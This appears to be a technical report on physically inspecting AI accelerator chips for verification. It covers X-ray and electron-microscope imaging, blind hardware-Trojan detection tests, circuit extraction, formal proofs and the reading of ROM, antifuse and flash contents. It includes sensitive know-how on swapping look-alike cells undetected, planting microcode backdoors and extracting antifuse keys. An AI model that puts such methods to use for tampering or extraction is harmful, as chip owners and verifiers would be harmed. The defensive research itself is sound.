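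To separate the layers, researchers have to take pictures from many angles. This is difficult with a flat chip because X-rays travelling along its length would have to cross too much material. In 2019 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California combined ptychography with laminography, an older X-ray technique in which the sample rotates while the beam strikes it at a slant. The institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* explains that the method removes the need to cut out small samples and allows different magnifications. The beam's angle was 61 degrees, according to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019), where the researchers proposed comparing the images with the original design to check for alterations.

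Laminography resolved about 19 nanometres in a 16-nanometre chip, but its slanted beam always misses some depth information. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), even a reconstruction from 2,000 scans left features ambiguous in the depth direction. A verifier could therefore be unsure whether two wires on neighbouring layers touch.

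In 2024 a team at the institute imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. They replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let them correct for a slight wobble of the beam. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours and that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut this to one hour. The article presents ptychography as a way to see inside a chip without destroying it, but the institute's announcement, *New X-ray world record*, says that the sample was less than 5 micrometres across and had been cut out of the chip with a focused ion beam.

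In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, researchers scanned a larger piece of a 16-nanometre chip at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The piece measured 25 by 93 micrometres and was 4 micrometres thick. The scan took 12.5 hours, but the first step of the reconstruction took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. More processors would shorten that step, since the computer can reconstruct each viewing angle separately.

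A laboratory without a synchrotron has to accept coarser images. NIST has built an instrument that fires an electron beam at a thin platinum film on the back of the chip, creating a tiny X-ray source a few micrometres from the wiring. Nakamura and colleagues used it to image six wiring layers of a 130-nanometre chip while keeping the flat sample in one piece. The newer detector in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* cut the imaging time for one region from about 240 hours to just over 10, with a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The team estimates that less than two hours would have given a similar image. It had first thinned the chip from both sides until only the six layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon remained.

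The last column of the table extends each experiment to a 2 mm² block at the same speed. It covers only data collection.

| Experiment | Chip generation | Area imaged | Time | Time for 2 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scherrer Institute, flat picture | 110 nm | 500 × 290 µm | 70 minutes | 16 hours |
| Argonne, three-dimensional | 16 nm | 25 × 93 µm | 12.5 hours | 1.2 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument, three-dimensional | 130 nm | about 25 × 10 µm | just over 10 hours | about 9 years |
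| Paul Scherrer Institute, three-dimensional at 4 nm resolution | 7 nm | less than 5 µm across | 40 hours | more than 460 years |

Even if the synchrotron upgrade cut the 40 hours to one, imaging the block at 4-nanometre resolution would take more than 11 years. Finer detail takes longer to image because, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of X-ray photons needed for a thin sample rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Making the NIST images ten times sharper would therefore take 10,000 times as many photons.

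Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute agree that speed is the obstacle, stating in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods lack the throughput to inspect chips on a large scale. They plan to use the regular, layered structure of chips to collect less data, which would also reduce radiation damage. Other recent experiments have used older chips. In *BeST* (2026), for example, researchers at a German synchrotron scanned part of a microcontroller made on a 40-nanometre process and reconstructed it in volume elements 8.8 nanometres wide.

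For now, X-rays would be most useful to a verifier on small areas that other methods have already flagged. If an SEM picture of a thinned die shows an unexpected structure in a chip that has no copies, the laboratory could cut out the surrounding few micrometres and X-ray them in three dimensions before removing anything more. The piece would survive, so another laboratory could repeat the measurement.

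### Power wiring on the back and stacked dies

Newer chip structures remove the easy route to the transistors through the back of the chip. A conventional chip has all its power and signal wires on the front and plain silicon on the back. In newer processes, such as Intel's 18A, the factory builds the transistors and signal wires, bonds that side to a second wafer for support, grinds away almost all the original silicon and adds the power wires on the back. The transistors end up between two sets of wiring.

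When a chip's power wires are on the back, an analyst working from that side has to strip them before reaching the transistors. The remaining silicon is extremely thin, which leaves less room for error. From the front, the analyst must grind away the supporting wafer and then remove every signal layer. The power wires are relatively wide, so the laboratory can scan them with large pixels. It can't skip them, because an attacker could alter them to cut off or weaken the supply to a security circuit without changing anything on the front.

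Gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers are introducing in the same generations, are also hard to image. Each one contains several thin, stacked sheets of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. An image from above or below shows mainly the outermost sheet. Cutting through the chip exposes all the sheets, but only in the transistors along the cut.

Some accelerators also stack processor dies. AMD's MI300 series, for instance, places its computing dies on top of larger base dies. To reach the lower die from above, the laboratory has to remove the whole upper die, and any tilt it introduces carries through to the lower one. If each die has 15 wiring layers, the analysts must keep the surface flat through all 30. The times in the scanning calculation apply to each die separately.

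A laboratory with two copies of a two-die stack can work on one copy from above and the other from below, so each die is close to the surface in one copy. In a taller stack, the middle dies have no exposed side, so the analysts have to remove at least one complete die to reach them.

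## Comparing the images with the design

The images show what the factory made. To judge whether that is what the parties agreed on, the verifier has to check three things: that the chip matches its layout file, that the layout file matches the claimed netlist, and that the claimed design has no backdoor. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. A foundry can add gates to a sound design, and a designer can hand over a netlist that omits a circuit in the layout. A designer can also put a backdoor in both files, in which case a chip that matches them exactly still has the backdoor.

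| Question | Method | Whom or what the verifier must trust | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chip match its layout file? | Image matching | The laboratory and the source of the layout file | Anything already in the layout file |
| Does the layout file match the claimed netlist? | Circuit extraction | The extraction software and the descriptions of the standard cells | A backdoor that is also in the netlist |
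| Is the claimed design free of a backdoor? | Design review and formal verification | The reviewers and their tools | Behaviour that nobody thought to check |

Most research on finding hardware Trojans in images covers only whether the chip matches its layout file. For example, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) assumes that everyone who designs, lays out and tests the chip can be trusted, and that only the foundry can't. This assumption suits an American verifier who trusts Nvidia but not the factory or the chips' owner, but a Chinese buyer who suspects Nvidia has to answer all three questions.

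### Matching images to the layout file

The software first has to work out which part of the layout each image shows, then identify the structures in it. Karadağ and colleagues describe programs that label every pixel as wire, via, transistor gate or background. Older programs rely on brightness or sharp edges, and some also use the factory's rules for the width and spacing of wires. Newer ones use machine learning. Once the software has traced the structures' outlines, it can lay them over the shapes in the layout and look for a wire that is missing, extra or joined to the wrong neighbour.

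Machine learning needs many example images from the same generation of chips. Stripping and imaging enough chips is difficult for any single organisation, according to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), which explores how several organisations could train a model together without pooling their images.

A manufactured chip never looks exactly like its design. Corners come out rounded, wires vary slightly in width, and foundries adjust the shapes on the masks to compensate for distortion in the printing. The software has to tolerate these small differences or it will raise thousands of false alarms, but too much tolerance will make it miss real changes.

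Trippel and colleagues distinguish Trojans that add circuitry, replace it or remove it. An attacker who adds gates needs empty space on the die and a route for the wires. Enlarging the die would be obvious to the customer, and moving existing circuits can upset the chip's timing. The added gates therefore usually go where the layout file shows filler cells, which occupy unused space and perform no logic. The software can check for them simply by flagging any logic in a filler position. Replacing one cell with another of the same size needs no extra space, so to detect this the software has to recognise the type of every cell.

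### Layout file or reference chip

If the designer won't hand over the layout file, the laboratory can compare the sampled chip with a reference chip. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) sets out the steps. Analysts thin both chips from the back, photograph them, stitch the images together and clean them up. Software then compares the two sets of images and marks the areas that differ. For a 130-nanometre chip 1.5 millimetres square, the lecture gives imaging times from about two minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the settings.

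A reference chip comes from the same manufacturing process as the sampled one, so it has the same rounded corners, and the software doesn't have to allow for differences between the layout and a manufactured chip. However, if both chips come from altered masks, they will match despite the alteration. To establish that a reference chip is genuine, somebody has to compare a chip from its mask set with the layout file or supervise its manufacture. Reference chips are therefore most useful for detecting alterations that make one chip differ from others made with the same masks.

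Comparing the images with a layout file can reveal a change that every chip shares, but the verifier has to rely on whoever supplied the file. A designer working with the inspected party could supply a file that already includes the Trojan. The file may also be incomplete, because designers license some circuit blocks from other companies, and the foundry may insert the detailed drawings of those blocks later. The verifier should ask for the final version that the mask makers used, which the designer will want to keep secret.

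A laboratory can also take its reference pictures from the sampled chip itself. The layout file gives the type of cell at each position, so the laboratory can compare each cell with others of the same type on the die. This works because a large chip repeats most cell types many times and an attacker would probably change only a few cells. It fails for rare cell types and for any type that the foundry has altered everywhere on the chip.

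*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes building reference gates into the unused space on the die. A built-in circuit tests these gates electrically within seconds, so the laboratory knows how each one behaves before using its picture as a reference. The designer has to include the gates before manufacture, so they can't help with chips that are already in data centres. They also wouldn't help to distinguish two types of cell that look the same. Al Hasan and colleagues aim to scan a 22-nanometre chip of 16 square millimetres in less than a day, but the paper doesn't demonstrate this.

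### A blind test on four chips

Some of the best public evidence on image matching comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023). The researchers split into two teams so that the people looking for changes did not know where the changes were. The red team made ten changes for each of four chips, built in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Four were added logic cells and six were replacements of one logic cell by another. The blue team had to find the changes using electron microscope images and the layout files.

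The red team could not modify the finished chips, as All About Circuits notes, so it edited the layout files instead. To simulate an added cell, it put filler in the file where the genuine chip had logic. This creates the same mismatch as a genuine file and an altered chip would, so the test is fair in that respect. However, the red team chose the positions at random, and the changes did not form working Trojans.

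To prepare the chips, the blue team milled away most of the silicon from the back, etched off the rest with choline hydroxide and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Software then aligned the images with the layout, correcting for the mirroring caused by photographing the chips from behind and for a slight distortion from stitching. Finally, it cut out a separate picture of every cell.

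The software searched the filler positions for vias to find added cells. To find replaced cells, it used template matching, which compared the picture of each cell with that of another cell with the same label in the layout file. Some cell types looked too similar for this to work, so the software could also reduce both pictures to masks showing only the vias and compare those.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
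|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False flags for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False flags for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
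| Computing time for detection | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged 517 unchanged cells, and dust or debris affected 161 cells.

Finding every added cell is encouraging, because a Trojan with its own trigger usually needs extra gates. But the samples are too small to estimate sensitivity reliably. A method that finds six changes out of six could still have a true miss rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. For a method that finds three out of six, the 95% range for the miss rate is about 12% to 88%.

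A Trojan with several changed cells gives the laboratory several chances to detect it. If the software had an independent 50% chance of detecting each replaced cell, it would have an 87.5% chance of detecting at least one of three. But an attacker who knows the method would pick replacements that the software is bad at recognising, and the misses would no longer be independent.

False flags would take a long time to check on a larger chip. The software wrongly flagged about 245 cells per million at 28 nanometres. At that rate, and with an average of ten transistors per cell, a 2 mm² security block on an H100 would have about 20 million cells and produce about 4,800 false flags, which would take an analyst 80 hours to check at one minute each. On the same assumptions, a whole H100 would produce about 2 million false flags, or 16 years of work for one person. The real figure could be lower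 because much of the die is memory rather than standard cells, or higher if newer chips are harder to read.

Imaging could also take much longer than in the scanning calculation. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one layer of a 2 mm² block would take about 75 hours rather than 67 minutes. One layer of an 814 mm² die would take about three and a half years with a single instrument.

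Puschner and colleagues imaged only the layer with the cells. Their test would not have detected an attacker's rerouting of a wire in the metal above, because every cell would still have been in place. A full comparison with the layout file has to include the wiring layers.

### Cells that look alike

The images of the smallest chip were noisier, which could explain the misses at 28 nanometres, but its cells may also have looked more alike than those on the larger chips. In March 2026 Dorschel and colleagues published a new analysis of the same images to find out which explanation was right. A better microscope would solve the problem if noise caused the misses, but it would not help distinguish cells that have the same visible structure.

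They compared cells by the positions of their vias. For each type of cell, the software picked 50 instances at random, aligned them and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which produced a map of the vias in a typical cell. Dust or noise in one picture rarely recurs at the same spot in the others, so this step removes most of it. Puschner and colleagues had used the first instance they found as the reference, so a speck of dust on that cell could spoil every comparison. Analysts checked the new maps by hand and had to correct fewer than one in ten.

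To compare two types, the software shifts one map over the other until as many vias as possible coincide. It matches two vias if they lie within half the chip's minimum feature spacing of each other. The similarity score is the number of matched vias divided by the total, so if 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the two via patterns are the same. Dorschel and colleagues compared only cells with equal widths and different functions, since those are the ones an attacker could usefully swap without disturbing the layout.

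| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.35 | 0.373 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of cells with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells found, new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False flags, new method | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| False flags, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

Most pairs were easy to tell apart in every process. Those that looked alike were mainly cells with opposite outputs. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres consist of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. At 40 nanometres, the identical pair is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0. Swapping the cells in such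 a pair reverses a signal without any change to the wiring.

These five pairs involve nine types of cell, because one buffer looks like two different inverters. The 28-nanometre chip has about 9,600 cells of these types, or 0.7% of the total. This still gives an attacker thousands of places to make a change that these images would not show.

When used as a detector, the new method flags a cell if its image fits some other type clearly better than the type in its label. A noisy image fits every type badly, so this method should raise fewer false flags than a test that checks only how well the cell fits its own label. The method detected all of the original replacements, including the three that the earlier methods had missed at 28 nanometres. It used the same images, so better software alone was enough to find those three.

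False flags improved less consistently. They fell sharply at 90 and 28 nanometres but rose slightly at 40. At 65 nanometres the software mistook bright spots for vias and flagged more than 5,000 cells, compared with six for the older method. Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced false flags at three of the four sizes, but their table shows a reduction at only two. They recommend using their method together with template matching, since the two fail for different reasons.

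Because the original replacements were not the hardest to detect, Dorschel and colleagues also simulated exchanges within the ten most similar pairs of cell types in each process. They labelled every cell of one type as the other and counted how often the software accepted the false label. At 90 nanometres, the method missed almost every exchange in the most similar pair and almost none in the others. At 28 nanometres, it had very high miss rates for the five identical pairs and much lower ones for the other five. At 65 nanometres, it missed about half of the exchanges in two of the ten pairs, although no pair was identical.

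They also used look-alike cells to weaken the protections of a small open-source processor in a design study, but never fabricated the altered chips.

### Better images or different cells

Laboratories can expect to get better at detecting changes between cells that differ visibly. In innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, who worked on both studies, predicted that a clean room would raise the detection rate and that machine learning would probably find the changes missed on the smallest chip. The 2026 analysis partly supports his prediction, although the improvement came from conventional statistics rather than machine learning.

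Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled analyst would do better than the software at telling apart cells with the same via pattern. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front could distinguish some of these cells, but they expect XOR and XNOR gates to look the same or nearly the same in that layer. Microscopy that shows doping could also distinguish some of them, but it would cost more.

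Designers can avoid the problem more easily by excluding look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid all nine look-alike types at 28 nanometres, their test design grew by only 0.013%, its power use rose by 0.022% and its timing changed by 0.047%. An attacker could still take one of those cells from the foundry's library, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The restriction has to cover both cells in each pair. Dorschel and colleagues would also like foundries to require a different via pattern for each type of cell.

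None of this can change chips already in use. For those, the verifier can use the layout file to list every look-alike cell in the security circuits and examine only those cells with a more expensive method. If 0.7% of the cells in a block of 20 million were look-alikes, the list would have about 140,000 entries. The laboratory could start with the cells that affect signature checks, keys and test access.

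### How far the results apply to AI chips

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in newer processes, because denser layouts are more regular, but the evidence for a trend is weak. They had only one cell library for each size, so the 28-nanometre result may partly reflect the habits of one library's designers. Similarity also did not rise steadily as sizes shrank. The 40-nanometre library had the fewest highly similar cells, and the 65-nanometre one had the second most. They also cite an earlier analysis of a 55-nanometre library that found no identical via patterns.

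The findings also depend on the type of image. Cells that look identical from the back of the chip in these images might look different in other types. The analysis covers only swaps of one library cell for another, not changes to doping or analogue behaviour. It also does not test whether electrical measurements could reveal a swap.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes the nearest comparable exercise on a newer process. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to make 7-nanometre layouts resistant to Trojans, while three experts tried to insert them. Even the best-defended layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so insertion remains possible at 7 nanometres. But the teams worked on files before manufacture, so the exercise did not measure how often a laboratory would detect a Trojan in a finished chip.

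A verifier should therefore not apply the detection rates from the 28-nanometre chip to an AI accelerator, whose transistors have a different shape and whose cells are much smaller. It would need to run its own blind tests on chips made with the same process as the ones it inspects, with changes chosen by people who know how the detection software works. It should also publish the images or share them with the other party. Dorschel and colleagues could test the explanation for the missed changes on the 28-nanometre chip only because Puschner and colleagues had released their images and files. Karadağ and colleagues tried to repeat the main results of the 30 papers in their review that had published tools or data, but succeeded with only seven.

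### From the layout to the netlist

Even if the chip matches its layout file, the verifier still has to know which circuit that layout forms. In circuit extraction, software finds the transistors and the wires between them, groups the transistors into logic gates and lists the connections. It then compares this list with the claimed netlist.

Once the laboratory trusts that the chip matches the file, it can avoid errors in the images by extracting the circuit from the file and comparing that circuit with the netlist. Chip designers routinely run this check, called layout versus schematic, on their own work before manufacture. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must confirm that the layout contains no analogue circuitry missing from the netlist. The software should therefore account for every shape in the file as well as confirm that every gate in the netlist is present.

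The extraction depends on knowing what each standard cell does. Reading the function from the cell's name is quick, but the name comes from a library that the foundry may have supplied, and a cell labelled as one type of gate could contain another. The verifier can instead work out the function from the cell's transistors. It needs to do this only once for each type of cell, and a library typically has a few hundred.

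A buyer without the layout file has to extract the circuit from the images, which is much harder. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* explains that an analyst works out the function of each type of cell by hand, and software then finds the other cells of that type and combines them with the traced wires. Hepp and colleagues describe how software that cannot recognise the cells has to list individual transistors and work out which groups form gates.

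Small reading errors matter more here than in image matching. An unclear via is one more spot to check when there is a layout file, but without one the software has to classify the via as present or absent, and an error changes the extracted circuit. If it misread one via in a million, a block with 100 million vias would have 100 wrong connections, any of which could hide a Trojan or look like one. Look-alike cells cause the same problem, because the extracted netlist may contain a buffer where the chip has an inverter.

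### Backdoors in the claimed design

A netlist shows how the gates connect, but not why they connect that way. Reviewers looking for a backdoor would rather read the design code, where signals have names and engineers have divided the circuit into meaningful parts. Translating the code into a netlist discards much of this structure.

The reviewers then need to check that the code and the netlist describe the same circuit. They could run the translation software again and compare the results, but Baker and colleagues warn that this is expensive and may not give the same output twice, so a mismatch would not prove that the circuits differ. A better option is equivalence checking, in which software tries to prove that two descriptions give the same outputs for all inputs, even if they use different gates. Designers already use such tools to check their own work.

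In a design review, engineers read the code and ask what each part is for. They look for inputs without a documented purpose, test functions that remain available after manufacture, and conditions that would never occur in ordinary use. Baker and colleagues also suggest standard test cases and red teaming, in which specialists try to break the design. Reviewers may not be able to tell a deliberate backdoor from a mistake, but the verifier has to treat both as a weakness.

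Formal verification can go further than testing. Engineers write a requirement as a mathematical statement, for example that the processor never runs firmware with an invalid signature. Software then tries to prove that the statement holds for every input and every sequence of steps, or to find a case in which it fails. Testing every value of a secret 64-bit trigger would take centuries, but a successful proof covers all of them.

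Large circuits are difficult to verify because a circuit that stores n bits can be in up to 2ⁿ states. With 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰. Verification software can avoid checking each state individually, but it can still run out of time or memory. Baker and colleagues describe the work as laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they think advances in AI could reduce the cost. They recommend verification for narrow designs, which is another argument for a small, separate security block.

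A proof also covers only the requirement that somebody wrote down. Proving that the chip rejects unsigned firmware does not show that it keeps its device key secret, so each requirement needs its own proof. The requirements must also cover the security block's connections to the rest of the processor.

The parties therefore have to trust whoever writes the requirements and runs the tools. They can reduce this need for trust if each side writes its own requirements and checks the proofs with its own software. A small program can often check a finished proof much more easily than a large one can find it, so a party does not have to trust the software its rival used to produce the proof.

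## Reading the code, keys and settings stored in a chip

Two chips with identical circuits can behave differently because they hold different data. For example, a processor may leave the factory with secure boot turned off, and the server maker turns it on by setting a fuse. If the server maker skips that step, the chip runs unsigned firmware even though every transistor and wire matches the layout file. A proof that the design rejects unsigned firmware doesn't apply to this chip if the proof depends on the fuse being set.

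The quickest way to read stored data is through an electrical test connection. However, the data passes through the chip's own circuits, so an altered chip could return false values. The laboratory can also examine the memory cells themselves with a microscope. If the two readings still disagree after the laboratory has ruled out its own errors, that is strong evidence of tampering.

### Boot code in read-only memory

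The factory builds the boot code into the chip's pattern as mask read-only memory (mask ROM). The presence or position of a transistor or via sets each bit. The pattern needs no power and survives opening the package. Chips made from the same mask set contain the same boot code, so imaging one of them well is enough to read it.

In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) read this kind of memory in an AMD Sempron 3100+, a PC processor made in a 130-nanometre process. The memory holds microcode, internal instructions that the processor uses to carry out complex commands. Each cell has a via on either its left or its right wire, and the via appears as a bright spot under an electron microscope. The team used software to convert the via positions into bits, then worked out that alternate columns were inverted and that the bits of one instruction lay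 in several parts of the memory. They did not report an error rate.

A verifier has an easier task because it knows the agreed code and can calculate where every via should be. It should compare the bits one by one rather than by hash, since a single misread bit changes the whole hash. If the laboratory misread one bit in 20,000, a 64-kilobyte boot ROM would produce about 26 mismatches, few enough to photograph those spots again. The verifier can't dismiss isolated mismatches as noise, because changing one bit may reverse the result of the signature check.

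### Fuses and antifuses

Manufacturers usually store serial numbers, settings and keys in fuses or antifuses. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main types. A laser fuse is a metal link on the top layer that the factory either cuts or leaves whole, and an optical microscope shows whether it has been cut. A metal fuse is a thin wire that melts when a large current passes through it, leaving a gap that is visible in an electron microscope. In a silicide fuse, the current pushes a metal compound towards one end of a silicon strip, leaving a bare stretch that is also visible in an electron microscope. All three keep their state without power, but to read them the laboratory has to stop stripping the chip at the layer that contains them.

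An antifuse, by contrast, starts as two conductors separated by a thin insulator, and a high voltage breaks through the insulator to connect them. In modern antifuses the insulator is only about a nanometre thick, so a scanning electron microscope can't show the break. A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip, can show it, but a commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues more than $3,000 per slice. They estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost over half a million dollars. Suppliers had long described antifuses as practically impossible to read.

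A public competition in 2024 tested that claim on the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) from the British company Raspberry Pi. The RP2350 keeps its security settings in antifuses and reads them early in start-up. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, nobody won by the first deadline, so the company extended the competition to the end of the year and doubled the prize to $20,000. The company received four valid entries, all requiring physical access to the chip.

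One entry came from the security company IOActive, where Zonenberg and colleagues work. According to IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), someone with the chip and suitable equipment could read the antifuses in "a matter of days". The team scanned the cells with a focused ion beam, which deposits electric charge. The charge drains away through a programmed antifuse but builds up at an unprogrammed one, so the two differ in brightness. After about a day of preparation, the team read 2,048 pairs of cells in roughly an hour. The contrast was strong enough for software to separate ones from zeros, and the readings matched the test patterns, although the paper does not give an error rate.

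The main limitation is that two neighbouring cells share a contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. For example, if programming a particular cell turns on secure boot, the laboratory can check that setting only when the neighbouring cell is blank. If the neighbour is programmed, the pair looks the same whether secure boot is on or off. A designer could therefore make important settings easy to check by leaving the neighbouring cells blank.

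Preparing the chip can also change the data. In an early test by Zonenberg and colleagues, milling the chip with argon ions set every antifuse in the array to 1. A laboratory that did this to a sampled chip might conclude that secure boot was on when it had never been enabled. The researchers switched to mechanical polishing, though using an ion beam on small areas did not appear to cause damage. The laboratory should also look at cells that ought to be blank. If those cells read as 1 too, the preparation may have changed the settings, and the reading is unreliable.

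The laboratory also needs a map of which cell holds which bit. Zonenberg and colleagues made theirs in about three days by programming two test chips with known patterns. A verifier may be unable to get blank AI chips to program, so it would probably need the map from the designer. It could partly test the map by checking that the chip's serial number appears where the map places it.

The team expects its method to work on antifuses from many foundries and processes, but it tested only one design, at 40 nanometres, and AI chips have much smaller features.

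A correct reading shows how the chip was configured, but not whether it always followed its settings. *Security through Transparency*, a conference paper on the same competition, describes five attacks on a locked RP2350 that used brief voltage disturbances, electromagnetic pulses or laser light. The attacks could reactivate disabled processor cores and debug ports, or make the chip start unverified firmware.

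### Firmware in flash memory

Flash memory on the circuit board holds the firmware that the owner can update. It stores each bit as a small electric charge trapped inside a transistor, and the charge remains when the power is off. The charge ranges from about 100,000 electrons in old memories to fewer than 1,000 in modern ones, according to Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods in *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*.

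If the flash chip works, the laboratory can unsolder it, read it with an ordinary programming tool, and compare the contents with the approved firmware. The laboratory needs a microscope only if the chip is damaged or if staff suspect that its circuits are returning false data.

Courbon and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal the charges stored in memory cells from the back of a thinned chip. They could clearly tell ones from zeros in two chips with two transistors per cell, but not in a third chip with one transistor per cell. One image covered 640 bytes and took 9.5 seconds, so they estimated that reading a 32-kilobyte memory would take about eight minutes. Heat and plasma etching can disturb the charges, and too much exposure to the electron beam makes all the cells look alike.

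Skorobogatov later recovered the complete firmware from an insulin pump's controller (*Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump*, 2017). The raw reading had an error rate below 0.005%, and he produced an error-free file from it.

In *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) read an EEPROM chip, a close relative of flash memory, from the airbag controller of a crashed van. An electrical surge had melted some of the chip's wiring and vaporised part of its silicon, a few hundred micrometres from the memory cells. The chip stores six check bits with every 32 bits of data, and all the check bits agreed with the recovered data. The team then put the data into a working controller of the same model, and standard software produced a full crash report.

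Check bits like these would also help a verifier tell whether the laboratory has read the memory correctly, even without an agreed copy to compare it with. They don't show that the contents are authentic, since the chip calculates new check bits whenever somebody writes new data.

| Memory | Process | What researchers read | Reported reliability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM in a PC processor | 130 nm | Microcode | No error rate given | Koppe and colleagues |
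| Flash, two transistors per cell | 350 and 210 nm | Parts of the memory | Ones and zeros clearly different | Courbon and colleagues |
| Flash, one transistor per cell | 350 nm | Part of the memory | Ones and zeros not clearly different | Courbon and colleagues |
| Flash in an insulin pump | 250 nm | Firmware from a 48 kB memory | Errors below 0.005%, then an error-free file | Skorobogatov |
| EEPROM in an airbag controller | 130 nm | All 16 kB | No errors against the check bits | Skorobogatov and Vertal |
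| Antifuses in a microcontroller | 40 nm | 2,048 pairs of cells | Strong contrast, but paired cells not separable | Zonenberg and colleagues |

These successes involved small memories and fairly old manufacturing processes. Skorobogatov and Vertal practised on blank chips before working on the original. They expect the work to be harder on chips made with smaller processes and to need automation for larger memories.

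Even an accurate reading of flash shows only what it held when the laboratory received it. The inspected party could have installed the approved firmware the day before, or restored an old copy of the memory, including any counter stored there. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, used low-cost parts to do this to a phone's count of wrong passcode attempts. A counter that matters to the verifier should therefore be in fuses, which the inspected party can't restore this way.

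Overwritten data might leave a trace. Skorobogatov's *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* explains that some charge remains in a cell after each erasure. Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods measured the charge remaining in individual cells in *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM*. Recovering deleted firmware this way would be much harder on a modern board, where each cell holds far fewer electrons.

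### Data that disappear without power

The processor's working memory holds data only while the chip has power, so an image of an unpowered chip shows the memory cells but not what they held. The contents take a short time to fade, and *Cybersecurity* (2022) describes attackers using liquid nitrogen to slow the loss while they copy the data. That doesn't help a laboratory that receives chips days after they were unplugged.

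Some devices keep a secret key in battery-powered memory so that they can erase it when they detect tampering. According to *Lecture 10*, from a university course on hardware reverse engineering, an analyst may have to open such a chip without interrupting its power. That would be very difficult with a large accelerator package, and a working tamper sensor would erase the key anyway.

Microcode updates, which change a processor's behaviour, can also disappear. AMD processors like the one Koppe and colleagues examined hold them in working memory and lose them at every reset. The team wrote an update that left division working normally unless the processor divided one particular number by another, in which case it skipped a byte and ran hidden instructions. This was possible because those older processors did not check a cryptographic signature on updates. AMD introduced strong protection in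 2011.

A laboratory that stripped such a processor would find unaltered microcode in the ROM. The update would remain only in the file it was loaded from, in the server's firmware or on its disk. The verifier should therefore copy the server's firmware and start-up files when collecting a chip. The verifier can also request attestation before shutdown, although that relies on the suspect chip's own circuits.

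Other chips derive their key from manufacturing variation instead of storing it. When the power comes on, each cell in a block of memory settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The chip combines this pattern with stored correction data to produce the same key every time. An ordinary image doesn't show these differences, and thinning the die could change how the cells settle. The laboratory can check the circuit and the correction data, but it would have to measure the chip while it is running to learn the key.

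### Which findings matter

The verifier needs a list of which values should be the same on every chip, such as the secure boot setting, and which may differ, such as serial numbers. Most discrepancies could have an innocent explanation, which the vendor's records may confirm.

| Finding | Where the laboratory looks | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code differs from the agreed version | Mask ROM | Every chip from those masks may start with a different program | The designer revised the code and issued a new mask |
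| Secure boot is disabled | Fuses or antifuses | The chip accepts unsigned firmware | The server maker missed a production step |
| A debug port is open | Fuses or antifuses | Someone with access to the board may be able to read or control the chip | The chip is an engineering sample |
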